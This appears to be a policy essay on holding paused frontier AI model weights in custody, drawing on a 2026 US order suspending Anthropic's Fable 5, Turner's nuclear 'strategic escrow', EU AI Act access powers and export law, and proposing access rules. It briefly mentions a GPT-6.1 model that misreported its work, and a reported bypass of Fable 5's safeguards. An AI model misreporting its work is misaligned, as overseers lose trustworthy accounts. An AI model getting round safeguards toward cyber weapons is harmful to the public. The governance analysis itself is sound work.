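On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to it and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. According to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

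The government's case was about security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI chief. Sacks says a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused.

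Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

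The department lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the bypass, because the government disclosed no specific threat. A developer can learn more about government custody from how the government handled the order. It had published no criteria for such an order, and it negotiated the terms for lifting the order in private. About a week before the order ended, officials also let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. That may have been sensible, since defenders need good tools, but officials were choosing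 who could use a model they had closed to the public. A government that held a paused model could do the same with less chance of anyone noticing.

The government also kept its side of the bargain quickly. Anthropic still had Fable 5's weights, so it was able to restore the model the day after the order ended. If the department had held the only copy, Anthropic would have needed officials to return the weights as well as lift the order, and officials could have asked for more in exchange.

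### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes and objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, though he finds the legal framework for the Fable order at least plausible on its face.

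An organisation that holds the Pentagon's view would make a poor custodian for a model whose developer has ruled out some military uses. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it controlled the model. If the Pentagon had held a working copy, the refusal would have depended on a deposit agreement, and on a judge's willingness to enforce it against a claim of national security. The Pentagon's argument still has some force, because elected governments normally decide what their armed forces may do, and a commander doesn't want to depend on software that a company can withdraw.

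Some evidence suggests that the dispute influenced the Fable order. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the order came from Commerce, not the Pentagon, and Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request.

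The evidence doesn't establish that the order was a punishment. But a custodian has to be acceptable to a developer even when the two are in conflict, and after these events Anthropic could reasonably refuse to leave its only copy of the weights with a US executive agency. A developer on better terms with the government might accept, though the deposit could easily outlast those good relations.

The Commerce Department had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the government's testers if that information can lead to enforcement. The Council proposes letting the department's testing centre assess models and a separate bureau restrict them, but only on the basis of the centre's written findings. A custodian needs a similar separation between the people who store a model and those who can punish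 its developer. But the deposit agreement shouldn't require a regulator to ignore a serious danger that its own tests reveal, because finding such dangers is one of the main reasons to have the deposit.

A government without full control could still supply guards and test machines, and one of its agencies could hold one of the five key shares.

### Letting the owner withdraw the deposit in public

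Most escrow agreements prevent the owner from taking the deposit back without someone's permission. In the 1990s, Stansfield Turner, a retired admiral and former director of the CIA, proposed a different arrangement for nuclear warheads, which he called strategic escrow. Under the plan described in *A New Nuclear Triad* (Turner, 1998), the United States and Russia would each remove warheads from their missiles and store them some distance away, on their own territory. Each would invite the other to send observers, who could only count the warheads going in and out.

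Either country could take its warheads back at any time. But the observers would see this, and Turner estimated that making the weapons ready again would take three or four days, which would give diplomats time to act. He argued that there was no risk because neither side would ever have fewer weapons than the other, and either could pause or reverse the process. The two presidents could also begin without a treaty. Salon's *A Pretty Scary Situation* (1997) describes a first step of 1,000 American warheads, with Russian observers also inspecting the missiles to check that nobody had fitted replacements. In the Los Angeles Times (1999), Turner proposed storing the warheads at least 200 miles from the missiles. Neither government adopted the plan.

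A developer could deposit a paused model on similar terms. The developer could withdraw the weights at any time and for any reason, but the custodian would announce the request at once and the key holders would wait 30 days before releasing their shares of the key. Nobody would have to decide whether the developer's reasons were good enough, and the custodian could not refuse to return the model. A regulator that objected would have those 30 days to go to court. Observers from rival companies could check the seals and the access log without seeing the weights.

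The waiting period would have to be artificial, because a custodian could send the weights back within half an hour. A more serious difference is that weights can be copied. A developer who kept a copy could use it without touching the deposit, whereas a country has to remove a stored warhead before using it. Russian inspectors could look at a missile to see whether it carried another warhead, but there is no equally simple check for a retained copy.

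Turner's claim about equal risk also assumes that both sides store similar forces. A developer that pauses alone can't assume this, because its competitors may carry on. Strategic escrow would therefore be better suited to a group of developers that had all given up their copies than to a single company making a copy deposit.

### What the European Commission can demand

A custodian's legal powers matter less if a regulator can already demand the model from its developer. In the European Union, *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, if the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. When the Commission requests access, it must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline,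 and a developer that refuses faces a fine.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede an evaluation.

These powers would let the Commission examine a model thoroughly, but the rules don't provide for long-term storage of the weights or require the developer to give up its copies. They may not apply to a shelved model, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the market. The Commission would have a better case if customers had used the model before the pause.

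The Commission may require the developer to turn off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This is reasonable, because a developer that saw the test questions could train a later model to pass them. But turning off the logs might leave nobody outside the Commission who knows what it did with the weights. A deposit agreement could address this by having the custodian keep the full log and tell the developer only who opened the deposit, when, and for what general purpose.

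*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the Commission's published powers with the US early-access framework, which applies to models above a classified threshold. The paper also says AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. An independent custodian might ease that reluctance by running the Commission's tests and returning only the results.

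### Trade secrets in a regulator's hands

An American developer might worry that a regulator would disclose its weights or use them to help a competitor. Monsanto made a similar complaint in the US Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To register its pesticides, the company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data that had cost it more than $23.6 million. Congress later allowed the EPA to use one company's data when considering another company's application, and to publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property without the compensation the US Constitution requires.

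The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing definite | No taking, because Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting secrecy |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data marked as trade secrets | Use or disclosure against that promise could be a taking |
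| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with known exceptions | No taking, because Monsanto knew the conditions and submitted the data anyway |

A federal law made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the Court held that the law was not a promise of confidentiality. A developer should therefore get an explicit promise before handing over the weights. The promise should cover use as well as disclosure, since the EPA could have helped Monsanto's competitors without publishing anything.

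Even a good promise has limits, since the Court said that Monsanto could seek compensation but that the lower court had been wrong to block the agency from using the data. Money would be a poor remedy for the public if a dangerous model leaked, and a model that had never been on sale might be hard to price. A developer that wants to prevent misuse should rely on the divided keys and treat a claim for damages as a last resort.

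The ruling may also protect a developer less than it first appears. Monsanto gave up its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, and the Court thought a voluntary exchange on known terms could hardly be a taking. A regulator could set similar terms for permission to release a developer's next model. The developer would have a stronger argument if a government simply ordered it to surrender its only copy, because the government would then have acquired the property itself.

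### Moving weights across a border

A custodian in another country might be more independent of the developer's own government, but that government may block the export of the weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required a licence for exports to any country, which the government would usually refuse for most destinations. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed the control, effective 19 November 2026.

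An American developer therefore no longer needs a licence just because its weights belong to a frontier model, although sanctions and controls on particular users still apply. But the government was already ignoring the 2025 control when it issued the Fable order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a licence from a single company, confidentially and without warning. Lawyers doubted that the letter could cover ordinary use of Fable 5, because a customer who sends a question never receives the model. That doubt would not help a custodian much, because a custodian does receive the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

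A release to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that foreign employees and contractors can trigger this rule. A custodian with international staff could therefore suddenly have to bar some of its engineers from the deposit. It should have enough people whose nationality permits access to keep the vault running, and the agreement should specify whether foreign testers who are barred will be replaced or the test postponed.

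Encryption can partly avoid the export licensing problem. US export rules generally don't treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and it is not stored in certain countries, such as China and Russia. An encrypted backup in Switzerland might therefore need no licence. Giving a foreign custodian the means to decrypt it could still count as a release, so key holders abroad would need legal advice before helping to open the deposit.

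Joint custody by the United States and China would be harder. The November 2026 rule also restricts advanced chips for data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that supplying computing power was not an export. Holland & Knight gives a threshold of 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. Testing the illustrative model would take 27 GPUs, far below that threshold. The obstacle would be the weights, and the two governments would probably have to write an exemption into any agreement.

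### Rules for opening the deposit

Under an access agreement, the custodian could store the encrypted files while the key is split among five outside holders, any three of whom can recover it. A separate panel of three people would decide on requests, with two votes needed for a decision. The developer chooses one member and the regulator another, and those two choose a chair. No panel member holds a share of the key. A deadlock occurs when the panel misses its deadline, for example because a seat is empty or the members can't agree on conditions.

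The weights stay on the custodian's premises, and all work takes place there, except when the custodian returns the weights or moves them to a successor. For every request, the custodian logs who asked, who approved, who entered, how long the model was readable and how much data left. The table lists what else the custodian would log in each case. These rules are a draft, and no custodian has tried them.

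| Reason for access | Who asks | Who approves | What else the custodian logs | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Regulator or developer | Panel, within 14 days | Hash of the test software, scores, sealed copy of the questions | Chair may approve a standard set of tests |
| Safety research | Developer's researchers or outsiders | Panel, after a review of the code | Research plan, every version of the code, all results that leave | Deposit stays closed; researchers can revise the plan |
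| Emergency defence | Head of a named government agency | Panel, including the chair, within 24 hours | Written finding, tasks, users, all outputs | Deposit stays closed unless a court orders otherwise |
| Court order | Court | Court, after the custodian has confirmed the order and told the developer | Order, people named in it, files they examined | If orders conflict, files stay sealed until the courts resolve it |
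| Developer's insolvency | Bankruptcy trustee or buyer | Panel and bankruptcy court | New owner, its written acceptance of the pause | Custody continues on prepaid fees |
| Custodian's failure | Developer, regulator or any key holder | Panel; no vote needed after two missed reports | Seals, and hashes before and after the move | Files go to a successor named in the agreement |
| End of the pause | Developer | Panel, using conditions fixed at the start | Evidence, decision, hash of the returned files | Arbitrator decides by a fixed date |

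The agreement should allow perhaps four evaluation sessions a year, to keep openings rare. Choosing testers would probably cause arguments. When judging whether its experts are independent, the Commission considers any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A custodian that banned everyone with such a contract might exclude many of the most capable testers. It could copy another part of the Commission's procedure, which lets the developer object to an expert but not veto one.

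Suppose OpenAI wanted to open the deposit for safety research, to find out why GPT-6.1 misreported its work. If its researchers found a repair, they would also be close to a product, and the panel would struggle to decide where research ended. The panel could let them take out measurements and a description of the method, but not the repaired weights or enough of the model's answers to train another model. If the panel deadlocks, the deposit stays closed, because a few weeks' delay usually does little harm to research.

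**Emergency defence.** A government might want a paused model to find weaknesses in hospital or power-grid software before an enemy does. The panel should ask why an available model wouldn't do, a question close to the one Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. The custodian could answer much of it by testing a public model on a sample of the same work. For emergency orders that shut down a model, the Atlantic Council proposes a written finding, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours and expiry after 30 days. The same safeguards would suit emergency use, but 30 days is too long. The whole Fable episode lasted 19 days, so a 30-day order would never have come up for renewal. Seven days would be better for a model that is supposed to be out of use.

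Key holders also have to be reachable at short notice. If each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable on a given day, the chance that at least three are unreachable at once is just under 1 percent, which is probably tolerable. A government in a hurry might ignore the panel and order the custodian and key holders to open the deposit. The agreement couldn't prevent this, but a government with power over only two of the holders would need help from another country.

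**Court orders.** Someone suing a developer might ask for the weights as evidence, although a test result would usually be enough. If a judge wants more, the judge could follow the Commission's rules for its own case files. Those rules let named outside lawyers and technical experts read confidential documents, if necessary on the Commission's premises, but not pass them to the company that hired them. A court may forbid the custodian from telling the developer about an order. The custodian should then record the order under seal and disclose it as soon as the court allows.

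Under the draft, a trustee who takes over an insolvent developer might also take over its right to choose a panel member. That member would then have a duty to the creditors, who want to sell the model. The existing member should therefore stay for a fixed term. The developer should also pay several years' fees in advance. As with software escrow, a bankruptcy court may still override the agreement unless a statute protects it.

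A custodian is more likely to decline gradually than to collapse, perhaps by cutting guards or skipping inspections. It will tend to deny that anything is wrong. Moving the deposit automatically after two missed reports avoids a dispute over whether the custodian is failing, much as ICANN can demand a registry's data after missed deposits. Only the encrypted files would move, and the key shares would stay with their holders.

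The agreement should name the tests and passing scores that would end the pause, because a condition such as "when the model is safe" would leave the panel to argue about what safety means. If the panel has 30 days and the arbitrator another 30, the developer could wait two months for an answer, which is a long time at the pace of OpenAI's recent releases. The deadlines could be shorter if the tests were ready in advance.

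The arbitrator might also fail to decide. For a voluntary pause, the fairest default is probably Turner's, which returns the model to the developer after a public waiting period. Few developers would deposit their only copy if they could lose it forever because the arbitrator never decided. If a law or court imposed the pause, the model should stay with the custodian by default, because the developer could otherwise escape the pause by delaying the decision.

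After returning the weights, the custodian should keep the log and the hash. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach of the AI Act, and steps in its investigation can extend that to ten, not counting time spent in court. Ten years would be a sensible minimum for the log, with longer storage if a case is still open.
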